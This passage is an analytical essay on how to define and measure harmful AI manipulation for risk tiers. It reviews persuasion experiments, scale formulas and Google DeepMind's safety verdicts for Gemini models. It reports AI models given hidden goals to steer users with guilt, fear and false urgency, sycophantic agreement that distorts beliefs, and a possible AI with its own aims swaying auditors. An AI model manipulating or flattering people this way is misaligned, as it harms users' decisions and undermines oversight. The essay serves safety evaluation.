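Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, more than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version considered it helpful.

The rates from Claude.ai probably understate harm, since people who regret an action may never return to the chat to say so. They also don't measure manipulation. Distorted beliefs arose mostly because Claude enthusiastically agreed with what users already suspected, and only rarely because it made things up. Many users asked for that agreement. Some of these conversations might meet a definition of manipulation and others would not, so an evaluator would still have to examine how Claude influenced each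 user.

### Losses that others can count

A fourth standard is harm to the person's money, health or legal rights, which outsiders can check whatever the person says. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, built financial losses into a quiz. They paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

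People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table gives the accuracy of the others.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, people's accuracy fell to 55.1%, only slightly better than guessing between two possible answers. This was 15.1 points lower than for people working alone and 7.3 points lower than for people misled by a human. When Claude argued for right answers, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points. A study that measured only how often people followed Claude's advice would not have separated these gains from the losses.

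Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards. An investor who learns only years later that a recommendation was bad would not have that protection.

A standard that counts losses wrongly includes cases where people give something up willingly. If an honest appeal from a charity's chatbot persuades a woman to donate €5,000 to famine relief, she is poorer but may consider the money well spent. The standard also misses losses that can't be measured in money, such as a friendship that ends over a message the sender didn't mean.

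### Two funds that differ only in their fees

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the four standards by designing a decision on which they all agree. For example, two investment funds might hold the same shares in the same proportions and differ only in their annual fees, which are 0.2% and 1.2%. Economists call the more expensive fund a dominated option because it is worse in one respect and better in none.

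Suppose 400 volunteers who want the highest return choose a fund on their own, and 30% pick the more expensive one, perhaps because they overlook the fee or take a high price as a sign of quality. Another 400 first consult a model instructed to sell that fund, and 55% of them pick it. The model has raised the share of people making the worse choice by 25 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 32 points.

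We can call this harm without relying on a disputed view of what is good for people. The volunteers wanted the highest return, would have chosen the cheaper fund if they had understood the fees, and would have no reason to defend their choice later. On €20,000 growing by 5% a year before fees, the more expensive fund would leave an investor about €2,900 poorer after ten years. In the experiment itself, the evaluator could use a bonus of a few euros and repay any losses afterwards.

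Without the unaided group, an evaluator might attribute all 55% to the model. The evaluator also has to check the transcripts for manipulation, because the test measures only the outcome, and a model that misread the fee table could produce the same 25 points by accident. A small effect would not be very reassuring, because fees are easy to compare and the model might still persuade people to choose a worse fund when the comparison is more complicated.

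Similar tests are possible for some other decisions, such as choosing between two packets of the same medicine at different prices, or between two contracts that are identical except that one waives the right to a refund. The quiz by Liu and colleagues also qualifies, since a wrong answer has no advantage over the right one. The shopping options in the study by Sabour and colleagues don't all qualify, because some customers might reasonably want the extra features of the product that exceeded their needs.

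Many important decisions have no dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Surgery may offer a longer life and medication a more comfortable one. A job in another city may pay better but take someone away from ageing parents. Leaving a partner, changing religion and choosing a political party also involve competing advantages, and people disagree about how much each advantage matters.

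### When the change is in what people believe

A person can benefit from a large change in belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else.

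*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article because the authors had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants, as Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected dataset of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 people in the main analyses and still supports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted at least two months.

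Evidence seems to have caused most of the change in belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied the conversation in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. When the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so it may have missed a small effect of the warning.

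The informed-choice standard explains why the conversations were good for these people, because they saw relevant evidence and ended up with a more accurate view of events. Their stated goals don't explain it, since they had not asked anyone to change their minds. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to mislead raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much, on average, as models arguing against the theories lowered it. An evaluator who recorded only the size of the change would give both about the same score.

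Many political and moral beliefs cannot be fact-checked the way conspiracy theories can. Suppose a woman who opposed assisted dying comes to support it after talking to a model. Well-informed people hold both views, and she will probably endorse whichever view she holds when asked. She has lost no money, and her only stated goal was to vote according to her conscience. An evaluator who counts her change of mind as harm has taken a side on assisted dying.

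One answer is to limit the tier to measurable losses. Neither a company nor a government would then have to decide which opinions are bad for people, a power that either could abuse. The tier would still cover some political manipulation, such as a chatbot giving people the wrong polling date, because they lose their vote whichever party they support. But it would exclude a model that swung an election with an invented scandal, even though the EU's Code lists damage to democratic processes among the harms.

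The other answer is to count damage to reasoning as a harm in itself. If the woman changed her mind because of an invented statistic, the model wronged her whether or not assisted dying should be legal. Akbulut and colleagues add the practical argument that, before release, a developer can observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its eventual effects on people. But every manipulative passage would then count as harmful, even if it persuaded nobody, so the harm element would add nothing to the element that describes the means.

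The second answer works better if the evaluator looks for evidence of harm in what people believe after the conversation, as well as in the transcript. Participants could answer factual questions about the issue, such as what safeguards a proposed law on assisted dying contains. The evaluator would compare their answers with those of people who had heard an honest case for the same side. If the first group believed more falsehoods, the model left them less able to decide for themselves. Running the test once with the model arguing for the law and once against it would keep the evaluator's politics out of the score.

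A tier should therefore use measurable losses for personal decisions and false beliefs about relevant facts for political ones. Neither measure covers disagreements purely about values, such as whether an embryo has the same moral standing as a child. A factual quiz can't detect a change in someone's values. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in their 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that such cases may exist because their method detects harm only when people recognise it and mention it in the same conversation. An evaluator can judge how the model argued about a question of values but has no neutral way to show that the person is worse off.

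## How many people and how much harm: setting the scale

A risk tier needs a measure of scale: how many people a model could lead to act against their interests, and how badly it could hurt them. Any persuasive model will sometimes talk someone into a bad purchase, as any shop assistant will, so a developer can't decide when a model needs safeguards using only a standard for judging whether one person is worse off.

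### Why limits from other risks fit badly

OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That suits a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, where the damage has one source and happens at an identifiable time. Manipulation can do as much damage through many separate harms, each too small for anyone to notice.

Suppose a shopping assistant learns to frighten people into buying worthless insurance, and over a year three million customers lose $400 each, or $1.2 billion in total. A developer could count this as one incident, because one model caused all of it, or as three million incidents of $400, each far below the limit. Deaths can be just as hard to count. If a model persuaded 100,000 heart patients to stop taking a drug, and this raised each patient's risk of dying that year by one in 1,000, about 100 more people would die.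 That is twice OpenAI's limit, but no doctor could tell which deaths the model had caused.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer can add up many small harms as well as estimate one large one. To add them up, it has to choose a period, such as a year, and decide which conversations to count together. A sensible rule would group conversations that share a cause, such as one operator's instructions or one behavior the model learned in training.

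### Counting the people a model changes

A simple formula gives the number of people whose beliefs or decisions a model would change beyond what would have happened anyway:

Additional people changed = people contacted × share who engage × (effect of the model − effect of the baseline) × share of the effect that lasts

The two effects are percentages of the people who engage. The baseline is whatever would have influenced the same people without the model, such as a leaflet or a television advertisement. The table shows two invented cases. In one, a campaign advertises a chatbot that few people open. In the other, the influence comes from an assistant people already use.

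| | Advertised chatbot | Everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 4% | 60% |
| People who engage | 200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Changed by the model | 3% | 3% |
| Changed by the baseline | 1% | 1% |
| Additional people changed at first | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 50% |
| Additional people changed in the end | 2,000 | 30,000 |

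The assistant changes fifteen times as many people as the advertised chatbot without being any more persuasive. To match it, the chatbot would need an advantage over the baseline of 30 percentage points instead of 2. Persuasiveness probably doesn't vary that much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, about 70% more than the 9.4 points for the average version they tested.

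The everyday assistant can also push millions of people in the same direction if it has a consistent lean. When three million people argue about politics with their friends, by contrast, much of their influence cancels out because they pull in different directions. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that a system able to persuade millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, because ideas would no longer have to spread from person to person.

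Rival models might partly offset each other's effect on an election. If two campaigns using these models each changed 30,000 votes in opposite directions, the election result would stay the same. But if both used invented scandals, they would have misled 60,000 people. An evaluator should therefore use the net change in votes to estimate the effect on an election, but include everyone misled by either side when counting the people harmed.

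Economists use a similar calculation in reverse to estimate how persuasive a message was. They divide the change in behaviour across a population by the share of people the message reached, and adjust for those who would have acted that way anyway. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how politicians assign blame, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94% on the widest assumption about reach, and about 9.45% if the messages reached only a tenth as many people. A developer who sees opinion shift after releasing a model would face the same uncertainty.

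### How many people change their minds

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots on voters before national elections in three countries. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one candidate, and then rated their preference again. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Accounts of the pro-Trump model's effect differ. Waldron gives a shift of 1.51 points among likely Harris voters, while a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives 2.3.

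The effects were much larger in the other two countries, Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by about 10 points. Participants in all three countries knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

The formula needs a share of people, so an average shift on a scale can't go straight into it. David Rand, a senior author of the study, gave figures that come closer. About one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The invented 3% is therefore not unreasonably high, although people who report a new intention in a survey may still vote as they always have.

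The baseline matters as much as the model's own effect. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) say that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point on a realistic estimate. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model's effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but those advertisements were tested in separate experiments. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with human persuasion directly. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

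In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three political issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The formula gives zero if the model and the baseline have equal effects, however many people the model reaches. But both models are old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models with campaign advertisements and presents AI as a powerful alternative to them.

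None of these results measures manipulation alone. When Lin and colleagues stopped the models from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. Some of the models' factual claims were false, but much of the effect may have come from ordinary argument. The baseline for counting manipulated people should therefore again be a model limited to honest arguments.

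### How long the change has to last

Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to fade within weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The chat about Republicans made people warmer towards them, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later. Lin and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in the United States, with about a third remaining after a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in Britain.

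The choice of measure can change the answer even within one experiment. In Chen and colleagues' immigration study, support for lower college fees rose by 13 points, and about 5 points of that rise (about 38%) remained five weeks later. On an index averaging three policy questions, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so 57% remained. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could make the model look considerably more or less dangerous.

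*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, but it shows a weakness in the formula, which applies one rate of fading to both the model and the baseline. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 27% of its lead over humans, which fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. Where possible, an evaluator should measure the difference between the model and the baseline again at the later date.

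A few studies found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who had used a chatbot in connection with a medical visit and still found an effect on their diagnostic tests three to six months later, although their access to the chatbot had ended with the visit. The patients may have kept asking other AI tools for advice, so the original conversations may not fully explain the later effect.

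For setting a tier, a change in belief only has to last until the person acts on it. A fraudster needs a victim to believe a story for the ten minutes it takes to transfer the money. A false rumour about a candidate can change votes even if people stop believing it the day after the election. In such cases the last term of the formula is close to 100%, even if a survey a month later would no longer detect the belief. Persistence matters much more when a person faces the same choice every day, such as whether to keep taking a medicine.

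An assistant might also repeatedly reinforce the same belief in people who use it every day. Nobody knows how far such effects accumulate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, studied partisan media and concluded that detecting accumulation from several exposures would take an unrealistic number of respondents. A developer has an advantage over academics because it can follow large numbers of consenting users for months. It could compare users who regularly discuss a topic with the assistant to a group randomly assigned to a version that avoids that topic.

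### Whether anyone would listen

Sceptics think the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit mass manipulation more than the difficulty of persuading them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on the effect per person and neglected how many people see a message. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, which would make lasting changes in public opinion difficult. Rand, whose experiments found large effects, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot "a high bar to clear".

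Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. In one campaign, which offered people $1 to take part, 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, the advertised chatbot in the table would change about 440 people instead of 2,000. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 additional votes.

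Chen and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumptions that chatbots would keep their full effect in real life, but that advertisements would be only 1% as effective as in the experiment, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median expert estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot, and conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat through mass persuasion than existing methods.

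The reply to the sceptics is that an assistant people use every day already has their attention, so nobody has to persuade them to click on an advertisement. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Even so, 60% is probably high for any one subject, because many people ask an assistant for recipes and never mention an election.

This audience is also unavailable to most would-be manipulators. A propagandist who pays for access to a model still has to find people willing to talk to it. The company that runs the assistant can reach its users, and so can someone who secretly alters the model. A manipulative habit learned in training would also reach them, without anyone directing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the concern that suppliers could gain political power by deciding which positions their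 models will argue for. The low engagement rate therefore suits misuse of a model by outsiders, and the high rate suits a fault in the assistant or abuse by the company behind it.

Influence operations, in which governments or other groups secretly try to shape public opinion, could avoid the problem by using posts instead of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had roughly two-thirds of a conversation's effect. If ten times as many people read a post as would hold a conversation, the posts would change about seven times as many minds. This estimate is probably too high, because people skimming social media are unlikely to read as carefully as paid participants.

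*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that political campaigns and covert operations now also use AI to exchange messages with the public, citing Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 among its sources. Such cases show that the danger is real, but they don't measure its size. Counts of posts, accounts or views show at most how many people were contacted, and may include other automated accounts. The AI developer would usually need data from the social media platform to estimate how many real people engaged, and would still need an experiment to estimate how many changed their minds.

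### When a few people decide for many

Counting the people a model influences understates the harm when those people have power over others. Suppose nine trustees manage €8 billion in pensions for 200,000 people. An investment firm gives them a research assistant that secretly favours the firm's own products, and its false claims lead five trustees to vote for putting €400 million into a fund that then loses 30%. The formula would count five people changed, although the pension members lose €120 million, or €600 each on average.

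A developer can compare such a case with mass manipulation by multiplying the probability of a bad decision by the harm it would cause. If the assistant had a 1% chance of bringing about the trustees' decision, the expected loss would be €1.2 million, the same as if a model manipulated 2,000 savers out of €600 each.

There is little direct evidence on how easily a model could mislead such people. The persuasion experiments described above recruited members of the public, who had no advisers to consult and little reason to check what the model told them. A minister or trustee usually has staff, hears from opponents and knows the subject better. But getting an official's attention is hardly an obstacle if they already use an assistant to summarise documents every morning. Leaving one option out of a summary could be enough to mislead the official, without any argument. The people who audit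 AI systems are decision-makers as well, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions the concern that a system with aims of its own could influence their judgement.

An evaluator could test this by giving experienced professionals a realistic case file in which one option is clearly worse. Half the professionals would work with an assistant that had a hidden goal and half with an honest one. Recruiting enough professionals would be expensive. If 40% of 50 professionals chose the worse option with the manipulative assistant, and 20% of another 50 did so with the honest one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 38 percentage points. The result would suggest a real danger but leave its size very uncertain.

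### Choosing a unit

A scale threshold could use any of several units, and the choice affects which models reach the tier.

| Unit | What an evaluator can measure before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People changed | The effect of the model and how long it lasts | Treats a trivial change like a ruinous one, and misses powerful individuals |
| Money lost | Small losses in experiments | Leaves out votes, health and relationships |
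| Decisions altered | Choices, donations and signatures | Requires a list of which decisions matter |
| Elections within reach | Only the model's effect on opinions or voting intentions | Depends on how close the election is |

"Elections within reach" sounds the most serious but is the worst threshold. If 30,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 60,000 votes, because one side loses each vote and the other gains it. That would reverse a result decided by 50,000 votes but not one decided by 70,000. Whether a model falls in the tier would therefore depend on how close the election is, even if the model stays the same. A model could also meet the threshold through honest persuasion, which is a legitimate way to win an election.

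Financial losses are easier to add up and work well for measuring harm from fraud and bad investments. But a tier based only on financial losses would leave out the heart patients who stopped taking their medicine and the voters who received a false polling date.

Counting altered decisions has the advantage of measuring what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) suggests that opinions may be a poor substitute. It measured both attitudes and actions, such as signing real petitions, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. But according to the summary of this work in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to act. An evaluator who ranked models by opinion change alone might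 therefore give the most dangerous model a low score.

The most practical main unit is the number of people per million contacted whom the model leads into a worse decision or a false belief that bears on a political choice. This counts only harmful changes, whether personal or political. If all the changes in the earlier table were harmful, the advertised chatbot would score 400 per million and the everyday assistant 6,000.

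Using a rate also keeps a company's popularity out of the definition. If the threshold were a total, a model could move into a higher tier just because its developer signed up more customers. The developer should fix the engagement rates in advance, one for misuse by outsiders and one for an assistant in daily use, so that nobody can choose a convenient rate after seeing the results. The number of actual users can then determine how urgently the company needs safeguards.

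Besides the rate, the evaluator should record how much each person typically loses, so that 400 people who lose their homes don't count the same as 400 who overpay for a phone case. A system should also be able to qualify for the tier through its influence on decision-makers alone, based on a published list of decisions such as approving a medicine or investing a pension fund, because five misled trustees would be too few to show up in any plausible rate per million.

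## How manipulative capability is measured in AI models

To apply a threshold expressed in people per million, a developer needs to know how many people a model can sway and how much of that effect comes from manipulation. Researchers estimate the effect in experiments with volunteers and check the transcripts for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues did both with Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

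### What a participant does

A British volunteer in the finance task believes she is testing an investment platform. She divides an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier one that may earn more, aiming for the highest profit over five years. She then learns more about the funds in one of three ways, which the researchers choose at random.

In the control group, each participant turns over six cards, three in favour of one fund and three against the other. In the other two groups, participants exchange at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which has a hidden goal of steering them towards one fund. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also tell the model to use specific manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they give it the goal without those cues and forbid it to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

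She then divides the £1,000 again, and the researchers test in two ways whether she will act on her decision. They offer her a meeting with a professional adviser about applying the strategy to her own savings (the in-principle commitment). They also give her a £1 bonus, which she can stake on her strategy with a chance of doubling it and a risk of losing half (the monetary commitment). Afterwards they explain that the funds are fictional, and she has to pass a quiz on the explanation.

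The other two tasks follow the same sequence. In the policy task, people rate a national proposal, such as ending the tax break on private school fees in the UK or replacing farm subsidies with cash in India. They can then sign a petition and donate some of a £3 or $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health task, they choose between two food supplements, one stronger and one gentler, and can give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups and supplements are also fictional.

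These tasks measure influence but reveal little about harm, because the riskier fund might suit one investor and the stable fund another, and the supplements involve a similar trade-off. Two funds that differed only in fees would have avoided this problem. The in-principle measure is also questionable in finance and health, because the protocol counts it as a success for the model when someone consults a professional before following a chatbot's suggestion, even though that person is protecting herself.

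Scoring beliefs also discards information. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when someone who starts on the opposite side from the model crosses the midpoint of the scale. Moving from 49 to 51 on a policy therefore counts as a flip, even though moving from 10 to 49 does not. People who start neutral or in agreement count as "strengthened" if they move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

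### Effects by domain

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance task, 327 people under explicit steering flipped to the model's fund and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 3.44 when calculated from the unrounded odds. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

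The share of people who flipped rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double, although the odds ratio was 3.44. Odds ratios exaggerate the change in likelihood when an outcome is common, so an evaluator has to convert them back into shares before estimating how many people per million a model would change.

The table gives the odds ratios compared with the cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second.

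| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| In-principle commitment | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Monetary commitment | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In policy and finance, the model changed beliefs more than actions. Under explicit steering, 40% of people in the policy task signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. The share who donated was 15%, compared with 12%, a difference that could be chance. In finance, 62% staked some of their bonus, compared with 52%. Six of the eight health ratios are statistically indistinguishable from 1, and under non-explicit steering the model strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did.

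The model appears most dangerous in finance, in large part because the baseline cards were weak there. The cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Under explicit steering, the model's shares were 49%, 56% and 59%, so it strengthened beliefs least often in finance, where its odds ratio was highest. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines may explain part of the difference between domains, and suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the raw shares don't rank the domains fairly either. A developer could lower its model's score just by writing better cards, so a tier has to fix the baseline in advance.

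Comparing the two groups that talked to the model comes closer to isolating manipulation, and it changes the ranking again. In health, 55% of people flipped under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering, a difference of 14 percentage points. In finance and policy, the difference was about three points. The instruction to manipulate therefore made the most difference in health, where the model had the least effect overall.

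The manipulative cues may not have caused that difference. Participants in the health task rated the model's knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 under explicit steering and 2.78 under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it follow its instructions rigidly and become less engaging. The longer list of tactics may have given it more to talk about. The researchers counted cues only in the policy task, where they had validated their method, so the counts can't show whether cues caused the difference.

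### Differences between countries

People in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between those two countries showed no significant difference. Indian participants made both kinds of commitment more often in the policy and health tasks, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

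These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. They show that Indian participants committed themselves more often after some form of persuasion, but not that Gemini affected them more than the cards did. The policy proposals also differed by country. The results are a good reason to run a separate control group in each country, but they are weaker evidence that the model's effect varies between countries.

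### Why more cues did not mean more influence

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of outsiders, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model checked every reply in the policy task and found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had a goal but no instruction to use such tactics.

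Cues were more than three times as common under explicit steering, but the results in the policy task were nearly the same in both groups. The model strengthened the beliefs of 56% of people under explicit steering and 55% under non-explicit steering, and 15% donated in both groups. Across all three domains, the two groups differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

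The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 56% and 55% runs from about −4 to +6 percentage points, which rules out a large effect of the extra cues on policy beliefs but not a modest one. If the true difference were three points, the extra cues would strengthen the beliefs of another 30,000 people for every million who had such a conversation.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it cast doubt on the people and institutions around them or maligned outsiders. No manipulative cue was significantly associated with what people did. The association between guilt and less belief change may not be causal, because a model may use guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. To test whether a cue affects beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign the cues the model uses.

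The cue counts are also uncertain. On clear examples labelled by experts, the judging model was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of these hard cases, their agreement with the judging model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with lay raters was slightly below 0. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to show that explicit steering produced more cues, but neither figure is precise enough to use as a threshold.

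The eight cues also do not include hiding a goal. In the policy task, participants rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. Their ratings averaged 3.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering, although the model argued for one side throughout. Posing as neutral while leaving out important facts is manipulative even without appeals to guilt or fear.

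A tier based only on propensity would include a clumsy model whose guilt trips don't work, and exclude one that rarely manipulates but does so effectively. A developer could also avoid the tier by training the eight cues out of its model, even if the model still misled just as many people. A tier based only on efficacy would include a model that teaches people well with honest evidence. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from persuasion. Evaluators need to take both measures from the same conversations and compare the results with those of an honest version of the model.

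### How Google DeepMind reached its verdicts

Google DeepMind had already used a smaller experiment to help decide whether it could release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the experiment, which involved 610 people in the UK. In the main comparison, 421 people talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read cards.

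Google DeepMind compares such results with its alert threshold for manipulation. If the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), the company adds safeguards as if it had. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. The company reported that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation CCL. The model had not reached any other CCL either, so the company judged it acceptable to deploy.

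Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when instructed only to help the user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring it. The company relies mainly on efficacy because its risk level concerns misuse, where a bad actor is deliberately trying to get results. That reasoning is sound for scripted fraud, but less convincing when an everyday assistant starts manipulating people unprompted, because propensity then determines how many people encounter the behaviour.

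Outsiders can't check the verdict on manipulation because the company doesn't report the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert. Its account of cyberattacks in the same report is much easier to dispute. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It then solved none of 13 harder challenges, and the company concluded that it was still below the level. A reader could argue that those 13 challenges were too hard to support that conclusion.

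The comparison between the two Gemini models is also weak. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, a difference of less than about seven percentage points would not have been significant for an outcome that about half of people reach. Several successive models could each be slightly more manipulative than the last without any of the increases being significant. The comparison with the cards avoids this problem, as long as the company keeps using the same cards.

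Google DeepMind measured behaviour by donations and petitions, which are also the measures in the policy task. Four months later, Akbulut and colleagues published odds ratios for belief change that were much higher in finance than in policy, and warned that results in one domain do not predict those in another. If they are right, a model well below a threshold for policy may not be below it for finance.

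Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and rarely got an overtly harmful reply. This test measured how often the model cooperates with such requests, but not how persuasive its replies would be.

Google has since released a much longer, 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google could not rule out that the model without safeguards was approaching its levels for cyberattacks and biological threats, or a lower threshold for evading human oversight. Manipulation is not on that list, which suggests that Google again considered the model well below the manipulation level. thezvi complains that the report gives many scores without a way to interpret them, and says that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. This approach relies heavily on trust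 in the company, especially for manipulation, where outsiders have fewer numbers to check.

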